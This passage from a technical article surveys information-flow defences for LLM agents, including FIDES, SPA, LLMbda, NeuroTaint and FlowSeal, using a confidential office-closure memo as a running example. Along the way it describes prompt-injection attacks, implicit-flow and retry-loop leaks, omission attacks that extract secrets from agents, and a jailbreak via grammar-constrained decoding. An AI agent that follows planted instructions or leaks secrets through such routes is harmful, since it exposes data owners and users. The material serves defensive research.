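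The fourth step is crude, but builders have few alternatives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and recommends assuming for now that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

Labels protect secrets the agent encounters at run time, but they don't restrict dangerous knowledge it learned in training, because an answer that comes from the weights alone keeps the question's label, which is trusted and public. Labels also don't cover permitted documents that are revealing in combination, such as the key-return ticket and the quote for moving desks.

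### Two policies for tool calls

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the check in step five:

- **Trusted actions:** a tool call with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted readers:** a call that sends data somewhere may run only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data.

The second policy protects the memo. If the assistant tries to enter the booking in a calendar that all employees can open, the program blocks the call because it has the directors-only label. It would also block a version in code or in French, because the check doesn't depend on the wording.

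The policy on readers doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent, but it limits the damage to flows that the company permits anyway. The policy on trusted actions lets the agent send a confidential document to anyone, provided nothing untrusted influenced the call, because it assumes the user intended it. That assumption works reasonably well against attackers but badly against careless disclosure like that in AgentLeak.

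FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. This makes sense if the user may read everything the agent can. The booking assistant has wider access than the employee, so its builder would also have to check that the employee may read the final answer, and the design allows this.

### What one confidential result costs

Once the memo is in the conversation, the assistant can't enter a booking in the shared calendar, invite the team or query an outside search engine. If the builder also checks answers, the assistant can't reply to the employee. Adding more data never loosens the conversation's label, so these restrictions last until the conversation ends. An untrusted result also blocks consequential actions, so after reading one email from outside the company, the agent can no longer make a payment.

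Costa and colleagues measured how policy checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. For a basic agent using GPT-4o, the checks reduced the completion rate from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks and from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks. The rate for travel tasks barely fell, because the policy allowed many of the tools they require even after the agent had read untrusted data.

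### Variables and quarantined models

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping data with stricter labels out of the conversation. When a tool returns data, the program compares each field's label with the conversation's label. If a field's label is stricter, the program stores the field in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible. For an email from outside, the model might receive the date and an authenticated sender address but not the subject or the body.

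The model can still use the variable's name in a tool call, and the program fills in the contents as it would for a placeholder. The policy check uses the contents' original label, so different parts of a call can have different labels. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. With the memo in a variable, the conversation stays labeled public and the assistant can book a room.

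Many tasks require a model to read the variable's contents. For these, the main model can send the variable and a question to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The program puts the reply in a new variable and gives it the join of the labels on the conversation and on everything the quarantined model read. A summary of the memo is therefore as restricted as the memo.

Sometimes the main model has to see the reply to decide what to do next. It can then require a fixed schema, such as yes or no, which constrained decoding enforces as the quarantined model writes. FIDES adds the type of the reply to its label, and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

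yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an attacker's instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on the reply even if its source is untrusted.

In one worked example, a user asks the agent to reserve a room at a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The reviews are untrusted, so the program stores them in a variable. The quarantined model checks the rating, the main model receives only "true", and the agent makes the reservation. A malicious review might change the result from "false" to "true" and cause the agent to book a bad hotel, but it couldn't redirect the agent to another task.

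Limiting each answer to one bit gives much less protection when the aim is secrecy, because three well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the closing office. The types don't reflect how many questions were asked, since the join of two yes/no types is still yes/no. A builder who wants to limit the total information revealed has to count the questions separately.

### One task, two planners

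Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The emails are untrusted, and the policy requires that the decision to send a message come from a trusted conversation. Costa and colleagues compare a basic planner with one that uses variables and a quarantined model. (A planner is the part of an agent that chooses the next step.)

| Step | Basic planner | Improved planner |
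|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | The text enters the conversation, which becomes untrusted | The text goes into a variable, and the conversation stays trusted |
| Summarise them | The main model writes the summary | A quarantined model reads the variable, and its summary goes into a second variable |
| Send the summary | The call comes from an untrusted conversation, so the program refuses it | The call comes from a trusted conversation, so the program sends the contents of the second variable |

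If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the basic planner's main model reads it and may try to follow it. With the improved planner, only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and that model can't forward anything. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the model to leave it empty. A stricter policy could also require the message body to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't complete the task.

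The variables don't loosen the restriction on readers. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, and only people who may read all three emails may read the summary. If one of the emails wasn't sent to the colleague, a strict policy would block the agent from sending them the summary, even though the user asked for it.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues therefore used a more lenient policy for sending messages. A message could break the rule on readers if the decision to send it came from a trusted conversation. This treats the user's request as approval to release the data. But an assistant that had read nothing untrusted could then carelessly include the memo in a message to the team and still pass the check.

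### What the proof covers

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that concerns the data stored by an agent's tools. Let d₁ be the stored data at the start of a run, and let g be the combined effect of the run's tool calls on that data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d₂ that differs from d₁ only in secrets,

g(d₁) ∼L g(d₂)

The symbol ∼L means the two results are identical in every public place. To test the property, someone could replay the same tool calls on data with different secrets and check that the public places end up with the same contents.

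Suppose a run copies the memo's file into a folder that everyone can open. Replaying the copy with a memo about Bristol puts different text in the folder, so the run violates explicit secrecy. Now suppose the assistant reads the memo and books a room in York because Leeds is closing. The replay makes the same booking whichever city the memo mentions, so the run passes, although the choice of York may reveal the closure. Noninterference would rule out this booking, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call that might write to a public place after a tool might have read a secret.

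Taken literally, the formula also misses some copying. If the model reads the memo and types "Leeds is closing" into a public message, those words are a fixed argument of the call. The replay sends the same words, so the formula holds. The label check is stricter and would still block the message, because the call inherits the memo's label.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The labels on the data are correct, and so is each tool's description of what it reads and writes. If nobody labelled the memo, FIDES would treat it like any other document.
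- The adversary sees only what tools write to public places, and doesn't see the model's queries or responses. The proof therefore doesn't cover an engineer who reads the prompts in a log.
- The model always gives the same output for the same input.
- The adversary can't measure timing, packet lengths or other side channels.

Correct labels are probably the hardest of these to guarantee in a large company. *APPA* (2026) presents a system for agents that use some unannotated tools. The system gives data a partial label, which combines the known restrictions with a list of the sources that still lack a label. This at least keeps missing labels visible instead of treating the data as public.

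### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested security by planting instructions in the data the agent would read, assuming the attacker knew which tools the agent had. Without policy checks, the basic agent with GPT-4o carried out 152 of these tasks, and FIDES carried out 21. With suitable policies, neither carried out any.

These counts come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks. The researchers did not count cases where the program had blocked the harmful call, where the policy allowed the action, or where the attack changed only the wording of an answer. This last kind of attack might make the agent praise a particular hotel. FIDES doesn't aim to prevent this, though the user would probably want it to.

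The table averages the share of tasks completed across the four settings when there was no attack.

| Model | Basic agent, no checks | FIDES, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 60.6% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Under the same checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. With the checks off, using variables lowered o1's completion rate slightly, by 6.3 points according to Costa and colleagues. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with an unprotected agent, which completed 84% of tasks with o1, while FIDES completed 61%.

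These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Some of the failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, which a better model would do less often. Others came from the policy. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, for example by following payment instructions in a file. Even a better model can't complete such a task if the policy forbids acting on the file.

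The tests are much better evidence about prompt injection than about documents like the memo. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which guaranteed that the labels were correct. They created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and left out constrained decoding because few of the tasks needed it. No one yet knows how many tasks FIDES would complete in a company with thousands of documents under different restrictions.

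Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. That version labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, so the memo and the employee's own calendar would both be private. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes further prototypes, including one for the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. In this approach, the agent asks the user for a decision when an action might reveal information to someone new.

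### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Variables help when the program can hide a result before the model reads it. If the model has already read ten documents and used two, its response still gets the labels of all ten. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of documents that influenced the response:

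1. The model writes a draft using all the documents.
2. The program tries a less restrictive label by removing every document that the label doesn't allow, then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same draft from the rest.
3. If the draft is still almost as likely, the program accepts the less restrictive label.
4. The model writes a new response from the remaining documents, and the program discards the draft.

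The second step uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a draft of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The program accepts a label if removing the documents raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the draft is "Your meeting is booked for Tuesday at 10". If the geometric mean probability of its tokens is 0.80 with the memo and 0.79 without it, the perplexity rises from 1.25 to about 1.27, so the program removes the memo. For "I avoided Leeds because the office is closing", the mean might fall from 0.80 to 0.10. The perplexity would then rise from 1.25 to 10, and the response would keep the directors-only label.

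The fourth step makes the method safe even when the estimate is wrong. If the program wrongly decides that the memo had no influence, the model writes the final response without it, so the answer may be worse but can't contain anything from the memo. An attacker who manipulates the estimate still can't access the removed documents. A refusal can still leak information, though, because it suggests that a restricted document mattered to the question.

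Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 models. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, each with a different label, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of questions. When the researchers instead prompted the models to identify the documents that had mattered, even the larger one was right for only 13%, so a model's own report of its sources is a poor basis for labels.

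The method did less well on longer texts. On pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, the smaller model found a less restrictive label in 57% of the cases where one existed, and the larger model in 39%. About a fifth of these less restrictive labels came from removing an article that the answer needed. With two labels, the method adds only a few model calls, but if every document has its own label, the number of calls can grow exponentially.

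*GIF* (2026) looks inside the model, instead of rerunning it, to estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. It does this by calculating the effect of small changes to the input. In one example, a user's private notes contain an address that has no effect on the answer. GIF assigns the address a flow of zero, while a simpler method based on the model's attention assigns it 9%. GIF's guarantee holds only for small changes, so it may not cover one as large as replacing Leeds with Bristol.

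### Checking the whole plan before it runs

When an agent chooses one step at a time, a restricted document it reads can influence every later choice. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an early defense that keeps untrusted data out of planning. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) goes further. Its agent writes a complete plan before running any tool, and its planner never sees the tools' results.

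The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch on a condition, and repeat steps in a loop. Before anything runs, a checker works through the plan and calculates the label that each value would have. For a step s that uses values x₁ to xₙ, the label is

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here pc is the label of the current position in the plan. When the plan branches on a condition, the checker adds the condition's label to pc for both branches. It can apply Denning's rule this way because the model has to write its branches into the plan.

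For the booking assistant, a plan might contain these steps:

```
memo = read("office memo")
if memo.closing_office == "Leeds": book("York")
else: book("Leeds")
```

Both bookings depend on a condition with the directors-only label, so neither may appear in a calendar that every employee can read. SPA rejects the whole plan before any tool has read the memo, so the rejection can't reveal which office is closing. If the plan's only violation is that it would show the employee something restricted, SPA replaces that item with a redaction marker and runs the rest.

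SPA also keeps labels between requests. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA has stored the invoice with its label, and shows the planner only a description of its contents. When the plan fetches the invoice, the untrusted label comes back with it, and a policy that requires a trusted account number blocks the payment.

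Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, and on a version they made by splitting each task into several requests.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, label checks off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests, label checks on | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests, label checks off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests, label checks on | 0.2% | 35.3% |

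Writing the plan first stopped nearly all the attacks. In the first test, the label checks stopped the remaining four of 949 attack runs but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. In the second test, AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan. The attacks were a weak test of what labels add, because few tried to plant something for a later request.

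Most of the lost tasks failed because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. SPA applies one requirement to all of a tool's arguments, whereas FIDES can allow untrusted text in the body of a message. Girrens and Wang suggest a separate requirement for each argument, which would probably recover many ordinary tasks. Tasks that need the agent to change course after an unexpected result would still be difficult because SPA never revises a plan.

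### Auditing finished runs

Labels show that a tool call might depend on the memo, but not whether it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, stresses that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as copied content. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) built NeuroTaint, an auditor that looks for both in the record of a finished run. It can't stop a leak because it runs only after the tool calls have happened.

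A builder first lists the sources to follow and the tool calls, called sinks, that could cause harm. NeuroTaint connects them in a graph, which it saves between sessions so that it can follow data through an agent's memory. For each sink, it then runs a series of tests:

1. It looks for a unique code that it attached to the source's text.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the call have in common.
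3. It compares their meanings using embeddings, first for the whole source and then for shorter passages.
4. If these find nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral.

The third test might link the memo to a message such as "our Yorkshire site won't be available this summer", which shares almost no words with it. The fourth might detect that the assistant booked York because of the memo. But the language model only predicts from the history what the agent would have done, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again.

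Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from source to sink. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing, delayed use of stored data or similarly faint traces. Most of the false alarms came from text that was on the same topic as the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge. Auditing a run took a quarter of a second on average.

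On those results, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which the researchers used to detect known paths from sources to sinks. FIDES is designed to restrict every call that might depend on a restricted source, so many of its "false alarms" come from the caution its guarantee requires. Missing 13 flows in 200 is acceptable in an audit that helps engineers find problems, but would be a serious weakness if nothing else kept the memo from the employee.

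A builder could use both, with labels to block calls and an audit of test runs to find sources that nobody labelled.

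## Leaks through decisions, and approved releases

An agent can satisfy explicit secrecy, the property behind FIDES, and still leak information through its decisions, for example by booking a room in York because the memo names Leeds. To catch such leaks, the software around the model has to label decisions as well as data, including decisions to leave something unchanged. All of this concerns run-time secrets like the memo.

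### A variable that never changes

Fenton described the problem in the 1970s. Here is a version for the booking assistant:

```
1  leeds_open = True
2  leeds_closing = True
3  if memo.closing_office == "Leeds": leeds_open = False
4  if leeds_open: leeds_closing = False
5  if leeds_closing: send(employee, "Leeds is closing")
```

Suppose the software relabels a variable only when the program assigns a value to it.

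| Line | Memo names Leeds | Memo names Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `leeds_open` is True and public | The same |
| 2 | `leeds_closing` is True and public | The same |
| 3 | `leeds_open` becomes False and directors-only | The program skips the assignment, so `leeds_open` stays True and public |
| 4 | The program skips the assignment, so `leeds_closing` stays True and public | `leeds_closing` becomes False and stays public |
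| 5 | The condition is public, so the message goes out | No message |

The employee gets the message if and only if Leeds is closing, yet line 5 uses only public data. In the Leeds run, `leeds_closing` keeps its value because of the memo, but line 4 assigns nothing, so the software doesn't relabel the variable.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this gap in CaMeL, an agent whose main model writes a program for the task without reading untrusted data. CaMeL blocks a program that checks whether an account balance is above some threshold and, if it is, emails an outsider directly. It allows the email if the program takes the detour described above.

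Fenton's own machine avoided the problem by giving every variable a fixed label. If `leeds_open` is permanently public, the machine blocks the assignment on line 3, and both runs continue with the same values. Denning reports that Fenton proved this check is sufficient when labels are fixed. Agents usually need labels that can change, because a variable may hold a public address and later a summary of the memo.

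When labels can change, the software can check every branch before the program starts, as SPA does. It can also apply a rule called no-sensitive-upgrade, which *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) explains with a similar example. Under this rule, a program may not turn a public variable into a restricted one inside a branch that depends on restricted data. The Leeds run therefore stops at line 3, while the Bristol run finishes without sending anything.

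### How single bits add up

Anyone who can tell a stopped run from a finished one still learns whether Leeds is closing. This leaks at most one bit, which most information-flow systems accept. But when a program fails, the model often writes another, which the agent runs instead.

In CaMeL, an ordinary Python loop handles the retries, and the label tracking doesn't cover this loop. Each attempt starts without labels, although the loop knows whether the software blocked the previous one. Suppose the offices have numbers from 1 to 8, and Leeds is number 6. Each program tries to make a forbidden assignment if the closing office's number is above some limit:

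1. With a limit of 4, the software blocks the program, so the number is between 5 and 8.
2. With a limit of 6, the program finishes, so the number is 5 or 6.
3. With a limit of 5, the software blocks the program, so the number is 6.

The loop now has the whole secret without its label. CaMeL censors some of the error messages it passes to the next attempt, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee. Such programs serve no legitimate purpose, so the danger depends on whether an attacker can influence the planner.

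If the program can send messages while it runs, one run is enough. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, give an example that works like this for the memo:

```
for office in offices:
    send(employee, office)
    if memo.closing_office == office: loop forever
```

The office whose name arrives last is the one that is closing. Checkers based on Denning's rules accept this program because the message is outside the branch that depends on the memo, and that branch assigns nothing.

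Askarov and colleagues proved that an attacker can do no better than such a brute-force search against a program that passes the checks. The time needed to reliably learn a secret grows faster than any polynomial in the secret's length. Such a program can leak a 32-bit number in under six seconds, but at the same speed a random 128-bit key would take more than 10²² years. The limit therefore protects cryptographic keys very well, but it doesn't protect a secret with only a few possible values, such as a choice among eight offices.

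### Conversations with labels

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close these gaps. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation with the model:

- When the program sends a message to the model, the conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the message's label.
- The model's reply gets the conversation's label. If the reply is code, it runs as if it were inside a branch with that label.
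- `fork` makes a temporary copy of the conversation for one computation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the current conversation.

A builder can make a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking a question there. The answer comes back with its label, and the main conversation doesn't change. FIDES and CaMeL build this separation into the agent, but an LLMbda program can use it wherever it's needed.

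A conversation can leak in the same way as Fenton's variable. Suppose a program sends the model a message saying that the meeting is in Leeds. If the memo names Leeds, the program sends a second message changing the location to York. It then asks the model where the meeting is. When the memo names Bristol, the program skips the second message, so the conversation stays public and the answer is Leeds. LLMbda applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to conversations, so when the memo names Leeds, it stops the program before the second message.

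### The noninterference theorem

Garby and colleagues proved that every LLMbda program, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies a form of noninterference. If two starting points, such as runs with different memos, look the same to an observer, then each final result that observer might see has the same probability in both, except for differences that could come from runs that never finish. Runs that the software stops count as unfinished.

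For the formal version, let μ(q) be the probability that a run finishes with a result that looks like q to the observer. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of not finishing. Two such lists of probabilities, μ and ν, are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third list ω whose total is at most 1, with

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q

For conversations C₀ and C₁, programs e₀ and e₁, and an observer m, the theorem is

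C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ imply ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

Here ∼ₘ means "looks the same to m", and ⟦C, e⟧ₘ is the list of probabilities for the results that m can see.

Suppose two assistants, A and B, behave the same when the memo names Bristol but differ when it names Leeds.

| | Offers York | Offers Leeds | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either assistant, memo names Bristol | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Assistant A, memo names Leeds | 50% | 0% | 50% |
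| Assistant B, memo names Leeds | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Assistant A passes because ω can assign 50% to York and 50% to Leeds. The only difference between its runs is that some that would have offered Leeds don't finish. Assistant B fails because ω would have to assign at least 90% to York and at least 50% to Leeds, which adds up to more than 100%. So, by the theorem, nobody can write assistant B in LLMbda if the memo is labelled correctly.

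Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compares only the runs that finish, but it wrongly rejects assistant A, whose finished runs offer York 100% of the time under one memo and 50% under the other. They took the definition above from a general method in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022).

The theorem also limits the size of the leak. Let d₀ and d₁ be the probabilities that the two runs don't finish. Then

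½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2

Assistant A is exactly at the limit because both sides equal 0.25. If every run finishes, the right side is zero and all visible results must be equally likely, as in full noninterference.

The proof constructs ω from an imaginary run that replaces any step with a dummy value as soon as the step's label becomes too restrictive for the observer. This run finishes at least as often as the real one. It also gives the same results for both memos, because it never uses either, so its probabilities can serve as ω for both real runs. Secure multi-execution gives the public copy of a program dummy values for a similar reason.

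### What the computer-checked proof covers

Garby and colleagues wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The interpreter, which runs the agent and calls the model, is also written in Lean, and another theorem connects its behaviour to the probabilities above. This connection matters because many leaks occur where software differs from its design. For example, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's software treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer string.

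The proof still depends on assumptions about everything outside the interpreter. Each reply from the model has to be a fresh random choice that depends only on the conversation, so a provider that carried memories from one customer's conversation to another's could break the guarantee. Someone also has to label the data correctly. The theorem doesn't cover dangerous knowledge in the weights, since the model is the same in both runs.

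The theorem compares only final results, and it treats all tools and data as part of the program. In the published tests, a tool such as a bank transfer changes a simulated record, which the program returns at the end, so a run that stops early sends nothing. With live tools, an agent could send several messages before stopping, and the program that names offices one by one would presumably become possible again. Garby and colleagues list interaction with external tools as a limitation.

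### Endorsing data without releasing secrets

Some tasks need an exception to the rules. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill described in a file, the account number comes from untrusted data, but the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers. Endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted, would allow the payment. Declassification is the equivalent for secrets, a decision to approve the release of something that depends on restricted data.

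In LLMbda, `endorse` can change only the integrity part of a label. An endorsed summary of the memo becomes trusted but is still restricted to the directors. A second theorem shows that noninterference still holds for confidentiality alone, for any observer, whatever untrusted data an attacker supplies and however often the program endorses it. The same mathematics would allow a declassification command that leaves integrity unchanged, but Garby and colleagues developed only endorsement.

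Endorsement also has no effect inside a branch that depends on untrusted data, so an attacker's code can't endorse itself. But if a program has already endorsed the attacker's text by mistake, code built from that text can endorse more data. A builder can prevent this by marking endorsed values and refusing to endorse anything derived from them.

### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Randori solves the retry problem by practising on invented data. The model can rewrite its program after each practice error, and these errors can't depend on the user's real data. The model then writes a final program, which runs on the real account.

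| Tasks completed without an attack | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori, label checks on, no endorsement | Not reported | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off, and much better than CaMeL did with them on. Part of that advantage comes from Randori's somewhat looser tool policies. The margins of error are also around 20 percentage points, because there were only 16 tasks, repeated three times.

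The researchers combined each task with nine attacks and repeated every combination three times with three models, making 1,296 runs. Randori resisted the attack in all but two. In both, the user had asked GPT-5.2 to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the false payment details because the user had told it to follow the file. Without endorsement, the label checks block both this attack and the legitimate payment.

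The security result is weaker evidence for labels than it looks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a step that would never appear in the program for the user's task, so writing the program first was enough to stop it. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 617 of 622 completed runs. The tests also covered prompt injection, so they provide little evidence of how well Randori would keep a memo from an employee.

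### Why some secrets have to affect public actions

Full noninterference would make an assistant that reads the memo nearly useless for any task whose results other people can see. It couldn't move a director's June meetings out of Leeds, because the shared calendar would then depend on the memo. It couldn't even help write the announcement of the closure. Password checks violate noninterference too, since accepting or rejecting a guess reveals something about the password.

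*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) makes the same point about ordinary software, which often has to release results computed from secrets. It also criticises earlier ways of limiting leaks because they don't account for who can influence the content or timing of a release. Suppose the directors let the assistant reveal whether one office will have rooms in July. The answer gives away at most one bit if a director chooses the office, but if employees choose, they can ask about each office in turn until they find the one that is closing.

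### Disclosure by omission

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes what can go wrong when a model handles approval by itself. One defence it tests is a prompt that tells the agent to check who is making any request for information, then wait for the data owner's consent. An automated search against simulated attackers produced the prompt, and two attacks from that search revealed only 1.9% and 3.0% of the private items. The researchers then designed attacks that don't look like requests for information.

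In one case, an outsider invites the agent to fill in its section of a shared document. In another, the outsider shares a page that mixes true and false statements and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves show the outsider what is true. For the memo, the page could list all eight offices as closing, and the assistant would delete seven lines, leaving only the office that is closing. An output filter that looks for private text would miss this leak because it is an implicit flow, meaning that the agent's choice of what to delete reveals the information.

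FlowSeal can stop this because the code that intercepts tool calls runs outside the model and acts even if the agent detects no privacy issue. A separate model compares a proposed output with the protected records and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. The data owner can also approve the release of particular records to a particular person.

| Defence | Private items leaked, shared document | Private items leaked, omission | Harmless tasks completed |
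|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with simple consent rules | 31.8% | 54.7% | 75.9% |
| Prompt with identity check and consent steps | 52.2% | 75.6% | 44.7% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal had a leak rate of 0.5% in the shared-document attack, compared with 52.2% for the stricter prompt, which was also much less useful. The simpler prompt was the most useful alternative. FlowSeal's completion rate on harmless tasks was 3.5 percentage points lower than the simpler prompt's, but it leaked far less in both attacks.

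The harmless tasks didn't require any private data, so they don't measure how well FlowSeal handles approved releases. In a separate test, sharing the data was the right outcome and the owner would consent if asked. The agent with FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the items, while agents with the other defences shared 61.0% to 85.6%. It also asked for consent less often, which makes it less useful to people who want to share data.

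### A model still makes the release decision

FlowSeal comes with a proof that protected data, or anything derived from it, can reach an unauthorised destination only if the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. This step therefore has the same uncertainty as an output filter, and FlowSeal's security and usefulness depend heavily on the checker. Leaks in the shared-document attack rose to 24.9% when the researchers replaced the checker with one that approved everything, and the agent completed none of the harmless tasks when they made it block everything.

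They give several reasons why the decision is easier to secure in the checker than inside the agent. The checker has only two inputs and two possible answers, so it doesn't need to plan or interpret a long task. It never receives the conversation in which an attacker builds up a false story. Code controls when the checker runs and tracks which records are relevant, so an attacker can't avoid the check by confusing the agent.

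A small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts supports the argument about isolation. PrivacyChecker, an existing defence, also uses a model to judge the agent's actions, but that judgement is only advisory and draws on text that the attacker can write. The omission attack revealed 34.7% of the private items under PrivacyChecker and none under FlowSeal. In one case, the attacker's page described the disclosure as medical coordination, and PrivacyChecker accepted this.

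An isolated checker can still make mistakes. In one published example, the agent rewrote private details in vague terms and submitted them for approval. The checker marked the rewrite SAFE, then blocked the content when the agent tried to post it. The researchers say that the checker's main weakness is paraphrase, and that an attacker might split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. They did not test prompt injection or timing.

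Decisions like the choice of York are probably harder to check than text. The checker would receive the memo and a request to book a room in York, which could be an ordinary booking. Like any monitor limited to a single run, it can't determine whether the memo caused the choice. For predictable cases, the directors could set a rule in advance, such as keeping Leeds available for bookings until they announce the closure.

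## Constraining the model's tokens, activations and weights

The rules so far act on the software around the model. Builders can also constrain the model itself, through its choice of tokens, its hidden states or its weights. Rules on tokens and hidden states mostly protect run-time secrets such as the memo. Changes to the training data or weights are the main way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

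### Masking tokens

Before each choice, constrained decoding removes every token that can't lead to a permitted text. Let y be the text so far, and P(v | y) the model's probability for the next token v. Let A(y) be the set of tokens v for which some permitted text begins with y followed by v. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

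P′(v | y) = P(v | y) / Σ P(u | y) if v is in A(y), and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over all tokens u in A(y). Suppose the booking assistant may only write replies that fit this small grammar:

```
reply → "room" city | "no" "room"
city  → "York" | "Bristol"
```

If each word is one token, a run might go like this:

| Text so far | Model's own probabilities | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Sorry" 50%, "room" 30%, "no" 20% | "room" 60%, "no" 40% |
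| "room" | "Leeds" 60%, "York" 36%, "Bristol" 4% | "York" 90%, "Bristol" 10% |
| "no" | "problem" 90%, "room" 10% | "room" 100% |

The masked model outputs "room York" 54% of the time, "room Bristol" 6% and "no room" 40%. It can never output "room Leeds", however an attacker words the request.

An output filter could enforce this grammar just as exactly by checking each reply against the three permitted ones. But it would block 86% of this model's replies, whereas the mask ensures that every reply is permitted.

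The mask distorts the model's preferences. Without it, "no room" makes up about 14% of the permitted replies this model writes. The mask raises that to 40%, because it allows "no" at the first step regardless of how unlikely the model was to continue with "room".

The guarantee covers the form of a text but not its meaning. A mask that bans the word "Leeds" still allows "our Yorkshire office", and the memo may still lead the model to choose York over Bristol. Leaving Leeds out of the grammar because of the memo would reveal the closure, as leaving it off the list of offices did. A grammar can also make a model less safe. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) found that ordinary code grammars raised the success rate of malicious requests by over 30 percentage points on average across ten models.

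A mask also restricts only the text it applies to, so if the builder constrains the answer but lets the model reason freely first, the model can discuss the closure at length in its trace. Constraining the trace as well would prevent this, but the model will probably reason worse if it has to use a fixed format.

Constrained decoding suits tool calls better than prose because tool calls already have a strict format. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) automatically converted the published specifications of web services into masks. With these masks, models no longer wrote addresses, request types or arguments that the specifications didn't allow. On 395 synthetic tasks for services such as Google Calendar and Slack, the average share of correct requests more than doubled. A builder could use the same technique to limit the assistant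 to approved calendars, but the assistant could still write the memo in a calendar entry's description field.

### AGDecode and program safety

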